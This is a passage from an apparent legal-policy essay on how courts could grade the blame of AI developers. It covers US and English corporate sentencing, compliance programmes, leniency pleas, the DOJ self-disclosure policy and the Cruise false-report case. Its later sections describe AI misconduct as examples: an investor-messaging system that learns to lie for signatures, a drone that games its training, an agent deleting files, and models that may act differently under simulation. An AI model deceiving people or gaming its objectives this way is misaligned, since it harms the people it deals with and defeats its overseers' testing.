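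Grilli and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, suggest that the lack of an effective programme "may be a contributing factor" in prosecutions. That is plausible, and federal prosecutors do consider a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it. But the sentencing data can't establish this link, because they exclude companies that weren't prosecuted. Testing for it would require comparing companies with and without programmes, chosen before anyone knew which would break the law.

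The sentenced organisations are also an unusual sample. About 70% had fewer than 50 employees, and a firm of that size is unlikely to have a compliance department. The fine formula doesn't cover environmental offenders, which made up 24% of the total, so fewer than 4,946 organisations could have received either reduction.

The figures suggest that having a programme on paper rarely earns a company credit in court. If 89.6% had no programme, roughly one in ten, or several hundred organisations, would have had something they could call one, and only 11 got credit for it. Senior involvement probably explains many of the refusals. Of the organisations sentenced under the fine rules, 58.3% had points added for involvement in the offence or tolerance of it.

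### The English approach: grading the risk

English courts use a different method for companies that endanger people. Since February 2016, they have sentenced health and safety offences under the Sentencing Council's guideline *Breach of duty of employer towards employees and non-employees*. The Council wrote it partly in response to complaints, noted in its consultation, that fines, especially on larger organisations, were too low for the harm done and the offender's culpability.

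The guideline has no points. The court places the company in one of four levels of culpability according to how far it fell short of the proper standard. The levels translate fairly easily to AI:

| Culpability | What the company did | A comparable AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Broke the law deliberately or flagrantly disregarded it | Releases a model that a regulator has ordered it to withhold |
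| High | Fell far short of the standard, for example by ignoring employees' concerns or recognised industry measures | Overrules its safety team and releases the model unchanged |
| Medium | Had safety systems but didn't follow them well enough | Has a testing procedure but skips part of it for a rushed update |
| Low | Made significant efforts that proved inadequate, or had no warning of the risk | Tests thoroughly but misses a new kind of failure |

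English courts consider precautions when they assess culpability, whereas Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines deducts points for them separately. The English approach seems better suited to AI incidents because it focuses on what the company did about the danger that led to the harm, while the American credit depends on a general programme for preventing crime. A developer might have an excellent system for detecting bribery without knowing what its model could do.

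The court then places the risk the company created in one of four harm categories, based on how serious an injury the breach could have caused and how likely that injury was. The offence does not require an actual injury, but if somebody was hurt, or the breach endangered many people, the court can move the case up a category or raise the fine within its category. A builder who leaves a scaffold unsafe for a month can receive a heavy fine even if it never falls.

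The English method's use of risk is an advantage for AI cases, because many AI failures will be near misses. Suppose a hospital's AI system prescribes a fatal dose and a nurse happens to notice in time. The financial loss is close to nothing, so two of the three possible base fines under Chapter Eight would be tiny or zero. Under the English method, a court would put the harm in a high category if such errors were likely to kill. That likelihood is hard to estimate. Courts have long experience with scaffolds, but a new model may have no track record, and the best evidence of how often it fails may come from the developer's own tests.

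The size of the fine depends on turnover. For an offence with very high culpability in the top category of harm, the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences* gives these figures:

| Size of company | Starting point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Large (turnover of £50 million or more) | £4 million | £2.6–10 million |
| Micro (turnover of less than £2 million) | £250,000 | £150,000–450,000 |

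The starting point for the large company is 16 times higher for the same culpability and the same risk. A fine of £250,000 could close a small workshop but might barely affect a large company, so the higher starting point doesn't mean that large companies are judged to be worse.

Even a £10 million fine may be too small for the largest companies. Courts had long been able to go above the range when a company's turnover "very greatly" exceeded £50 million. Since the guideline changed in June 2025, they should consider doing so, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row. The guideline still doesn't define a very large organisation, but Litchfield, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, infers from appeal decisions that a company with a turnover above £400 million probably qualifies and one below £300 million probably doesn't. The biggest technology companies have turnovers far above £400 million.

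Turnover is a better guide than headcount to what an AI company can afford, but it can understate a company's resources. A start-up could spend a billion pounds of investors' money on a dangerous model before selling anything, and it would count as a micro business on turnover alone. An AI regulator that adopted the English scale would also need to consider a company's funding.

### What would make an AI developer's programme effective?

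The Guidelines define a compliance programme as one designed to prevent and detect crime. An AI developer's safety work mostly addresses other questions, such as whether a model will help somebody make a weapon or behave unpredictably, so much of it would earn no credit under Chapter Eight as written. But most of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's requirements for an effective programme still make sense if "serious harm" replaces "criminal conduct".

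An organisation must have written standards and procedures. For an AI developer, the natural equivalent is a published safety framework that states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Commission doesn't require the standards to be published, but publication lets outsiders compare what the company promised with what it did, and the company can't quietly rewrite a public document after an accident.

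The organisation must also monitor whether people follow the programme, evaluate it periodically and assess the risks of its particular business. For example, the Commission says that a firm whose sales staff can set prices needs controls against price-fixing. By the same logic, a company whose product can write software needs to test whether it will write malicious software. It needs to do this before release and again when it gives the model new tools or a new use, because the risk changes with every update.

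The person who runs the programme from day to day must have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board. In an AI company, that authority ought to include the power to stop a release, or at least to force the board to decide, because a safety team without it can only issue warnings. The Commission also requires incentives that support the programme. A developer that pays its managers large bonuses for launching on time, and nothing for finding a dangerous flaw, would have trouble meeting that requirement.

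The Commission doesn't treat a programme's failure to prevent the offence as proof that it was ineffective in general, although a second offence of the same kind casts doubt on it. A small organisation can use simpler arrangements if it shows the same commitment as a large one. That allowance is sensible for a local builder, but it should be narrower for AI developers. A laboratory of thirty people may reasonably do without a training department, but if its model is as capable as a large company's, it needs equally demanding tests.

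Credit for such a programme would also ease the problem that, under the grades of mental state, a developer who tests carefully creates evidence against itself. The X-ray company could cut its fine from $20–40 million to $8–16 million with the programme credit alone, if nobody senior was involved. A similar discount would give AI developers a reason to look for danger. They would lose the discount if an executive ignored the results, so they couldn't profit from testing and then carrying on as before.

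### The problem of cosmetic compliance

Critics of the American system doubt that courts can tell an effective compliance programme from an imitation. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, made the best-known version of this argument in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct, and argued that many may be just for show. Codes of conduct and training sessions are easy to copy, but outsiders can't easily see whether they change anyone's behaviour. If the law rewards them anyway, companies spend money on appearances and face too little deterrence. Lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services also have an interest in keeping the standards elaborate.

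William Laufer objects in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) that a compliance programme can make a company less careful. Once a company has bought enough compliance to protect itself, it has less reason to avoid risk, like a driver with generous insurance. The risk remains because the company can blame a junior employee for breaking the rules while senior managers keep rewarding the results of rule-breaking.

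Judges gave credit to only 11 organisations in thirty years, which suggests that codes of conduct did not easily impress them and partly answers Krawiec. But companies probably get most of the benefit of a programme earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge or settle. Those decisions usually involve no trial and little public explanation, so a cosmetic programme could help a company at that stage without affecting the sentencing data.

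AI developers could produce cosmetic programmes. A safety framework can be full of promises too vague to break, and a company can choose tests that its model is sure to pass. The best evidence that a programme is more than cosmetic is that the company has at some point given something up because of it, for example by delaying a release or removing a feature that customers wanted. A court can also ask whether a safety team ever refused its approval, and what happened to the people who refused. A company with no such episodes may have built safe models, so their absence doesn't prove that the programme was a sham. But if every release was approved before a serious incident, a judge should ask whether anyone was able to refuse.

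Laufer's worry is a reason to look closely at who signed what. Suppose a company's framework requires a mid-level safety manager to approve each release. She has four days to review a model that took a year to build, and everyone understands that the launch date is fixed. When the model does harm, the company points to her signature as proof that it had a process and that she failed to follow it. A court should not give the company credit for her signature, because she was never in a position to withhold it.

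## Which pleas for leniency carry over to an AI developer?

A developer whose precautions fell short can still ask for leniency on other grounds. Offenders commonly plead that they were under pressure, made an honest mistake, meant well or had never been in trouble before. Courts accept these pleas mostly because there are limits to what can fairly be expected of a human being. Some of the reasons apply to a company too, but others only to the engineer who built the system or the executive who approved its release.

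### Pressure from rivals

A getaway driver gets a lighter sentence if the robbers threatened him, because the threat made it harder to refuse. An AI company's nearest equivalent is the plea that a rival was about to release a similar model, so the company would have lost customers and investors by waiting.

The law gives little room to a plea of competitive pressure. Duress under the Model Penal Code requires unlawful force or the threat of it, and the defense is unavailable to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where such threats were likely. Until the Sentencing Commission abolished departures in 2025, the US Sentencing Guidelines allowed leniency for milder coercion but excluded "economic pressures upon a trade or business". That exclusion seems right, since losing money is an ordinary cost of obeying the law. If competition counted as mitigation, every developer could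 point to the others, and the whole industry would receive leniency for a danger its members had created together.

The plea of competitive pressure often includes the claim that the harm would have happened anyway. A burglar doesn't get a shorter sentence because another burglar was on his way to the same house. A developer has a better argument if its model was safer than the rival's and drew users away from it, because the release may then have reduced the total danger. But this argument is about benefit rather than pressure, and the developer would need evidence that the rival's release was imminent.

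Individuals can face more personal pressure. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test or lose her job, and she would lose her visa without the job. She has no defence of duress, since nobody threatened force, but Hart's argument about a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing supports a lighter penalty. The chief executive has a much weaker plea if he chose the launch date himself.

### Honest mistakes in an immature science

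A mistake mitigates blame for a company as it does for a person, because someone who misreads the facts hasn't chosen the harm. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle may not be to blame at all. If she didn't read the label, she is partly to blame, though less than someone who knew it was the wrong drug.

AI developers can also plead that nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. This is true, and it helps explain how a developer could test seriously and still miss a dangerous failure, but it is a weak excuse for one that hardly tested. A developer can measure how often a model fails without knowing why, just as doctors could see which patients bled on aspirin during the roughly seventy years they prescribed it before anyone worked out its mechanism. If the tests don't show whether a model is safe, the developer knows that too, and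 can start with fewer users or give the model fewer permissions.

In December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Under this guidance, unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, according to Smalley (2026) in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. Jorge Monroy, a consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that civil jurors may still treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts a similar shift for cyber incidents that AI agents cause. No court has to follow these predictions, but the logic is sound, because the first developer to suffer a new kind of failure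 can plead that it was unforeseeable, and that plea is no longer available once several others have suffered it.

Individual engineers can plead mistake on the same terms. An engineer who relied on a colleague's faulty test results has a strong case, but an executive who never asked for results does not.

### Good motives and public benefit

A man who steals medicine for his sick child is as guilty as one who steals it to sell, but most people would want the father to get a lighter sentence because he acted out of concern for somebody else rather than greed. A company's motive is harder to establish. The researchers may have wanted to help patients while the sales team wanted a bonus, and both supported the release. A mission statement proves very little, but it would be better evidence if the company gave something up to help patients, for example by supplying a diagnostic model to rural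 clinics at a loss.

If a court has already put a developer in a lower grade of blame because the release would help doctors, it shouldn't reduce the penalty again for the same reason, even if the evidence of that benefit is good. Good work elsewhere doesn't count either. A company's cancer research doesn't make it less to blame for a chatbot that explains how to sabotage brakes, just as a surgeon's operations don't make her less to blame for driving drunk.

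The plea of good motive is more convincing from an individual whose motive is clear. Suppose an engineer disables a filter because it keeps blocking suicidal users from seeing a helpline number, and the change also lets through instructions for making a poison. She is less to blame than a colleague who disables the same filter to improve usage figures, and would be even less to blame if she had checked for side effects first. Somebody convinced that AI will save millions of lives can talk themselves into almost any risk, so a good motive should count for little without some sign that the person took the danger seriously.

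### Following industry custom

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radios would have brought the tugs a storm warning in time, but the owner hadn't supplied any. Only one line on that coast equipped its tugs with radios, and the others relied on sets their crews owned. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand agreed on appeal with the trial judge that the tugs were unseaworthy.

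In the key passage, which Whitney reproduces in *Economics 319*, Hand conceded that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. He stressed that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. An AI developer that skips a cheap and effective test can't defend itself by showing that its competitors skip it too.

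Following industry custom is even weaker evidence of prudence in AI than it was in coastal shipping. A handful of companies set the custom, and they all save money if none of them runs an expensive test. A run of safe releases may also have been luck. A captain who steams through fog at full speed and hits something is careless even if fifty ships before him did the same and arrived safely.

*The T.J. Hooper* was about liability, however, and following industry custom can be mitigating even when it doesn't prevent liability. The tugs' owner would have been more to blame if every rival had carried a radio and he had refused to buy one, because their example would have shown him what he was doing wrong. A developer that matched its competitors' best practice can also argue that it was less to blame, unless its own staff had told it that the practice was inadequate. Falling below custom is more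 reliably aggravating than following it is mitigating, as in English health and safety cases.

The plea of having followed custom is stronger for a junior engineer, who learned the custom from more experienced colleagues and cannot change it, than for the head of safety at a leading laboratory, who helps to set it.

### A clean record

Von Hirsch's sympathy for a first lapse can extend to an engineer with twenty blameless years, but not to a company, which has no inhibitions that could lapse. A company's clean record can still show that its procedures used to work. For an AI developer this is weak evidence, because the company may be only a few years old and each model can do things that the last one couldn't. The record may also be clean because nobody looked for problems. A log of near misses and what the company changed after each would be much better evidence.

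American rules already give companies little credit for a clean record. Under Chapter Eight, earlier misconduct adds points to the culpability score, but its absence takes none away. The Justice Department also treats repeat offending as an aggravating factor when it decides whether to prosecute, and Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *The Disclosure Calculus*, trace how its definition has changed:

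| Year | Earlier cases that prosecutors focus on |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Criminal cases within ten years and civil or regulatory cases within five, including those of parent companies and affiliates |
| 2025 | Criminal cases within five years, for similar misconduct by the same entity |
| 2026 | Criminal cases within five years for any misconduct, or at any time for similar misconduct |

The 2022 rule on parent companies and affiliates would be the best one to apply to AI developers. Without it, a developer could put each new model into a new subsidiary with a clean record.

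### Subordinates, and the employee who objected

A minor role is a mitigating factor because junior participants have less control over what happens. Companies can rarely make this plea, since nobody orders a developer to release a model. A small contractor working to a client's specification comes closest, but it could have turned down the work. The plea is one of the strongest for individuals. An engineer who built one component on instructions and never saw the test results is far less to blame than the executive who saw them all.

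An employee's objection can count both for and against her. Suppose an engineer writes to her director that a model explains how to sabotage brakes and isn't ready for release. He tells her to prepare the release anyway, and she does. Her message shows that she cared about the danger, but it also proves that she knew of it, while a colleague who never noticed can claim to have been merely negligent. It would be perverse to punish her more than that colleague. Her objection might have prevented the harm, and punishing her for it would teach other engineers to keep their worries out of writing.

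How much her objection reduces her blame depends on what else she could have done. If the release needed her signature and she gave it, one email doesn't count for much. If the decision was out of her hands and she had already taken the matter to the board, she bears hardly any blame. The email also counts against the director and the company.

### The argument over later conduct

Developers also ask for credit for what they did after the incident, such as reporting it, helping investigators, compensating victims and apologising. The objection to giving any credit goes like this:

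1. The blame for an act depends on what the person did, knew and wanted at the time.
2. Later conduct can't change those facts.
3. So later conduct can't change how blameworthy the act was.
4. The penalty should depend only on how blameworthy the act was.
5. So later conduct shouldn't change the penalty.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to give credit has to reject a premise or find a way round the conclusion.

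One reply is that later conduct can't change the past, but it can help judges infer what somebody's attitude was. Suppose a company discovers at two in the morning that its AI agent is deleting customers' files. The company probably took the danger seriously beforehand if it shuts the agent down within minutes, but probably didn't if it spends two days on a press statement first. This evidence becomes less reliable as the reward for good conduct grows. If a confession is known to halve the fine, a cynical company will confess as fast as a decent one. Boards also tend to replace executives after a scandal, and the new executives' candour shows nothing about their predecessors' attitude. The best evidence is what the company does in the first few hours, before the lawyers take over.

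Another reply is that seriousness depends on harm as well as blame, so the fourth premise is too narrow. A developer that withdraws a faulty model before it injures ten more people has reduced the harm, even though releasing the model was just as careless. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for every user at once, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Compensation also repairs some of the harm, but a court could order most of that compensation anyway, so the credit should go mainly to developers that pay quickly or pay more than they owe.

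The incentive argument contradicts the fourth premise. Reducing the penalty for companies that come forward may prevent more harm than a full penalty that gives them a reason to keep quiet. This argument is particularly strong for AI because competing models may share a flaw, so one company's prompt report can protect people who have never used its product. The reduction is less fair, however, because two equally blameworthy companies may pay very different amounts.

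Of the mitigating factors that concern conduct after the harm, remorse is the hardest to apply to a company. A judge can try to tell whether an engineer is sincerely sorry, but a company has no feelings to assess, and its apology may be the work of a public relations department. A company can publicly admit fault, which makes it easier for victims to sue, and it can change how it works. Those steps deserve credit as cooperation and repair rather than as remorse.

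### The Justice Department's self-disclosure policy

American prosecutors have built the incentive argument into a formal bargain. On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offences, and stated openly that it was meant to encourage companies to come forward. The law firm Paul Weiss sets out the terms. The Department will decline to prosecute a company if it:

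- voluntarily disclosed the misconduct to the Department;
- cooperated fully;
- put things right in good time, which includes finding the root cause and disciplining those responsible;
- has no aggravating circumstances against it.

A company that escapes prosecution must still give up its profits from the offence. A "near miss" category covers companies that reported in good faith but not in a way that counts as voluntary, or that have aggravating circumstances. Such a company normally gets an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, with no independent monitor and a fine 50–75% below the bottom of the Guidelines range. In other cases, prosecutors decide the outcome themselves.

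These terms can be worth more than the points the Guidelines give for self-reporting. Even with full self-reporting credit, the X-ray company whose head of product ignored signs of fraud faced a fine of $20–40 million. As a near miss, it would pay $5–10 million. If the Department declined to prosecute, it would pay no fine but would give up the $12 million it had made.

A voluntary disclosure must meet much the same timing test as self-reporting under the Guidelines. According to Andrews and colleagues, a Department official indicated in 2023 that most disclosures within six months had counted as timely, but prosecutors found that the chemicals company Albemarle had waited too long at about nine months. A company that receives an internal whistleblower's report has at most 120 days to disclose.

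Several features of the policy fit AI incidents badly. It applies only to crimes, and many AI accidents involve none. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that aggravating factors, such as the seriousness of the offence, can still override the promise not to prosecute. A developer therefore has the least assurance when the harm is most serious. A report made only to a regulator, such as an AI safety agency, generally doesn't qualify, although prosecutors may make an exception for one made in good faith.

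It is harder to decide whether a developer deserves leniency for reporting an incident when the law already required the report. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Expands the Reach of Its Policies on Self-Disclosure of Corporate Misconduct* describes an earlier policy under which a disclosure didn't count as voluntary if a regulation or contract compelled it. A short-lived February 2026 programme from the Department of Justice's Manhattan office excluded only disclosures that a company already owed to the Department itself. This narrower exclusion seems better for AI, because if mandatory incident reports earned no credit, each new reporting duty would weaken the incentive to go to prosecutors as well.

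The law firm Steptoe doubts that the incentive is as strong as it looks, because leniency remains discretionary, internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars, and the Department largely ignores the chance that it would never have found the offence. Suppose a developer has made $2 million from an offence that no outsider has noticed. Disclosure would cost it that $2 million plus $3 million for an investigation. If it stays silent and gets caught, it will lose $20 million in all, so silence is cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in four. A robotaxi crash on a city street would almost certainly come out, but a fraud about a model's private test results might not. The policy therefore gives developers the least incentive to disclose the offences that outsiders are least likely to discover on their own.

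Some companies do accept the bargain. Campus Eye Management, an optometry practice in New Jersey, was the first healthcare company the Justice Department declined to charge under the policy, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*.

The policy doesn't apply to individuals, as A&O Shearman notes, and a company that wants full credit must identify the people responsible, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This requirement is a good way to reach guilty executives who would otherwise hide behind the company. But it also gives executives a reason to name the engineer who ran the release instead of the director who overruled her. Prosecutors should therefore ask who gave the orders before they give the company credit for naming anyone.

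The Department's December 2026 guidance on AI gives some support to the idea that a company's conduct after an offence is evidence about the system it had in place beforehand. Smalley reports that prosecutors may credit a compliance programme that failed to prevent misconduct, and that detection that leads to timely repair and self-reporting can "strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". Instructing an AI system to follow the law isn't enough to show that a programme works.

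### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that was required to cover events after the crash but left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it never corrected the report, and another report ten days after the crash also omitted the dragging (U.S. Attorney's Office,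 Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

California suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars. The company removed its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). Cruise also offered $75,000 to settle allegations of a cover-up that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. NHTSA separately fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the federal crime of filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and run a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms for three years.

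The criminal charge was for the report, not the crash. A human driver had started the accident, and Cruise might have earned a good deal of sympathy by arguing that its engineers never foresaw a person trapped under a stationary car. But leaving the dragging out of the report was a new offence, for which the company was plainly to blame, so the objection that later acts can't change earlier blame doesn't apply. The video makes the case less simple, since a company bent on hiding the dragging would hardly have handed over footage of it, but a regulator shouldn't have to watch a video to find out that a written report is false.

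Prosecutors then treated Cruise leniently over the false report, citing the thorough internal investigation it had conducted and published, its willingness to share some privileged documents, and the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible. Cruise offered to cooperate only after it learned that the government was investigating, so under the 2026 policy it probably wouldn't have qualified for a promise not to prosecute. Its later candour also came after the change of leadership, so it is poor evidence of the company's attitude on the morning after the crash. The best justification for the leniency is the incentive it gives other companies to help investigators.

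The two federal payments came to $2 million, a small penalty compared with the loss of the licence. Much of the real penalty fell on staff who lost their jobs, few of whom could have had any part in the report.

### How far each plea carries over

| Plea | For a company | For an engineer or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Does not | In part, if refusing would have been very costly |
| Honest mistake, immature science | In part, if it tested seriously | Carries over, if the person made reasonable checks |
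| Good motive | In part, if not already counted | Carries over, if the person took the danger seriously |
| Industry custom | In part, unless it knew better | In part, more for juniors |
| Clean record | In part, as weak evidence of good procedures | Carries over |
| Subordinate position | Does not, with rare exceptions | Carries over, especially after a serious objection |
| Disclosure, cooperation and repair | Carries over, mainly to reduce the penalty | Carries over, mainly to reduce the penalty |
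| Remorse | Does not | Carries over, if genuine |

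## How does blame work when the system itself has no intent?

Grading blame by a person's state of mind is harder when the harmful decision came from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

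### When nobody chose the harm

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write to its investors. The system learns that people sign more agreements when it makes false claims about the company's products, so it starts making them. No employee reads the messages before they go out. This example comes from *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

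If a salesman had knowingly written those messages to win agreements, an English court could convict him. Nobody can prosecute the system, because it isn't a legal person. The employees didn't know about the false claims, and the Law Commission thinks it may also be hard to prove that the company was reckless, since it may not have foreseen this risk or may reasonably have thought it very unlikely.

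The general difficulty goes like this:

1. The two highest grades of blame, purpose and knowledge, require somebody who wanted the harm or was practically certain of it.
2. The system selected the harmful act, but the law doesn't recognise it as having a mind.
3. The people behind the system have minds, but none of them wanted the harm or was practically certain of it.
4. So the highest grades apply to nobody.

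On this argument, when an AI system does something that would earn a human a heavy penalty, there may be only lesser faults to punish, or none. The people behind the system may still be to blame if they were reckless or negligent.

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name, Andreas Matthias argued that this breaks down for machines that learn, because the manufacturer or operator can in principle no longer predict their behaviour. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

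A drone experiment shows how a machine can learn something nobody meant to teach it. The trainers wanted the drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, it shut off and somebody carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it got near the edge, because a person would then carry it where it was supposed to go. The criminal law scholar Thomas Weigend retells this story, and in *Forms of Robot Liability* he adds a second cause of the responsibility gap, which is that so many people and firms contribute to an AI product that it may be impossible to find the one whose mistake caused the harm.

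Matthias's conclusion is stronger than his premise supports. People are often responsible for harm they couldn't have predicted in detail, as when a man drops bricks into a busy street. But the responsibility gap is real for the highest grades of blame, and lawyers and philosophers have tried to close it in several ways.

### The system as an instrument

The oldest approach is to ignore the system's "choice" and look only at the humans. Criminal law has long done this with people who can't be blamed, under a doctrine called innocent agency. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had never asked the child to do anything.

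The same reasoning applies whenever a person uses an AI system to do what that person wants. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, compare such a system to a rock, which commits no battery when somebody throws it. They expect almost all crimes involving AI to be like this. The person may still be liable even if the result was unexpected. If a bank robber sets off an alarm that frightens the animals in a nearby zoo, and they break out and trample somebody, the law can hold the robber liable.

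Innocent agency doesn't apply to the investor case, because no human had the guilty purpose. The law could still examine what the people who built the system knew, as the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) did in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange with hardly any orders, and B2C2's software sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The buyers hadn't chosen this price, since the exchange's software had placed their orders. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

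Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. But two programs had made the contracts, and no human on either side knew about them at the time. The court therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. It asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and B2C2 won.

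This was a contract case, not one about punishment, but two parts of the reasoning would apply well to AI developers. The programmer needed to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. The court would also have counted anything he learned after writing the program, up to the moment of the contract, if he had then left it running to profit from the mistake. A developer that discovers its system is giving investors false information and leaves it running is in much the same position.

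The method has a serious limit, however. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what Mr Boonen had programmed it to do, so his reasons for setting the price explained the sale. A modern AI agent learns much of its behaviour in training, and a particular message it sends to an investor may not reflect any programmer's reasons. The humans' knowledge is still the right evidence of how much they are to blame, but it may show only that they were careless.

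### Objective standards

If nobody had the required state of mind, the law could stop requiring one. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) recommends this. The law already holds people to objective standards in many areas. In negligence, for example, a careless driver can't escape liability by proving he thought he was driving well.

Ayres and Balkin propose two rules. First, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Second, where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, it should require the people who design, maintain and use an AI program to act reasonably. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what crimes a politician has committed, and it invents some. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that the newspaper knew the story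 was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable care to prevent such inventions, as in a case about a badly designed product.

They argue that AI should be treated differently because requirements about state of mind mostly protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof of a guilty mental state before a state can convict somebody of making threats, partly because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of prosecution. An AI program has no such fear and no political liberty to protect. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. That seems right, because otherwise a company could reduce its legal risk by replacing its sales staff with software that gives customers false information.

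The proposal works much better for liability than for grading blame. A test of reasonableness separates defendants who took enough care from those who didn't, but a sentencing judge has to distinguish carelessness from malice. In American copyright law, for example, a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model can't infringe wilfully and would ask whether the humans acted reasonably. But a developer can act unreasonably without being wilful, so the court still has to find out what the humans knew before deciding whether to grant the higher award.

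Presuming intent is also dangerous. If a court presumed that the system meant to deceive investors and attributed that intention to the company, it could sentence a company that tested carelessly as if it had planned a fraud. Courts should use objective standards to decide who pays, and evidence of people's actual states of mind to decide how much punishment they deserve.

### Defining intention without a mind

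A third group of researchers thinks we can say what an AI system intended without deciding whether it has a mind. In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2023), Hal Ashton turns several legal kinds of intent into tests for algorithms, including intending something as an end, intending it as a means, and being practically certain of a side effect. Some offences, such as certain kinds of market manipulation, depend on why somebody acted. Ashton is concerned that without a definition of intent, nobody can instruct a trading algorithm not to commit such an offence or establish that it has.

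The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner gave an influential formal definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The idea is that if you did something in order to bring about a result, you would have had no reason to do it had the result been going to happen anyway. A simplified version needs only two quantities:

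- EU(*a*) is the value that the system expects from action *a*, given its goals and beliefs.
- EU(*b* | *O*) is the value that it would expect from an alternative action *b* if outcome *O* were going to turn out just as it would have after *a*.

The system intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if its expected utility satisfies EU(*a*) > EU(*b*) for every alternative *b*, but EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b* | *O*) for at least one alternative. The full definition also requires that *O* include nothing superfluous and that the system prefer the intended result to the other possible results.

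Take the investor case again, with invented numbers. The system gets 10 points for a signed agreement. A false message produces a signature 60% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. Lying also costs the system 1 point on average, because some investors complain. It therefore expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points from lying and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from honesty, so it lies. The next step is to guarantee various outcomes and see whether lying is still the better choice:

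| What would happen anyway | Points from lying | Points from honesty | Did the system intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investor signs as often as after a lie | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| The investor believes the false claim | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| The investor loses money | 5 | 2 | No |

If the investor would have signed whatever the message said, the system would have done better to tell the truth and avoid complaints, so it lied to get the signature. It also intended the investor to believe the lie, because that was how it would get the signature. But if the investor were certain to lose money either way, the system would still have had the same reason to lie, so the loss was a side effect. A lawyer would probably say the same of a human salesman who wanted his commission and didn't care what happened to the client.

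The obvious objection is that nobody can look up a large AI model's goals and beliefs directly. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related definition and shows how to infer intentions from behaviour instead. An investigator could run the system many times in a simulation where the investor has already signed. If it stops lying, that is evidence that it had been lying to get signatures. No court can rerun a human defendant's decision like this. The simulation results could still mislead if the company has since updated the system or if the system behaves differently in simulations.

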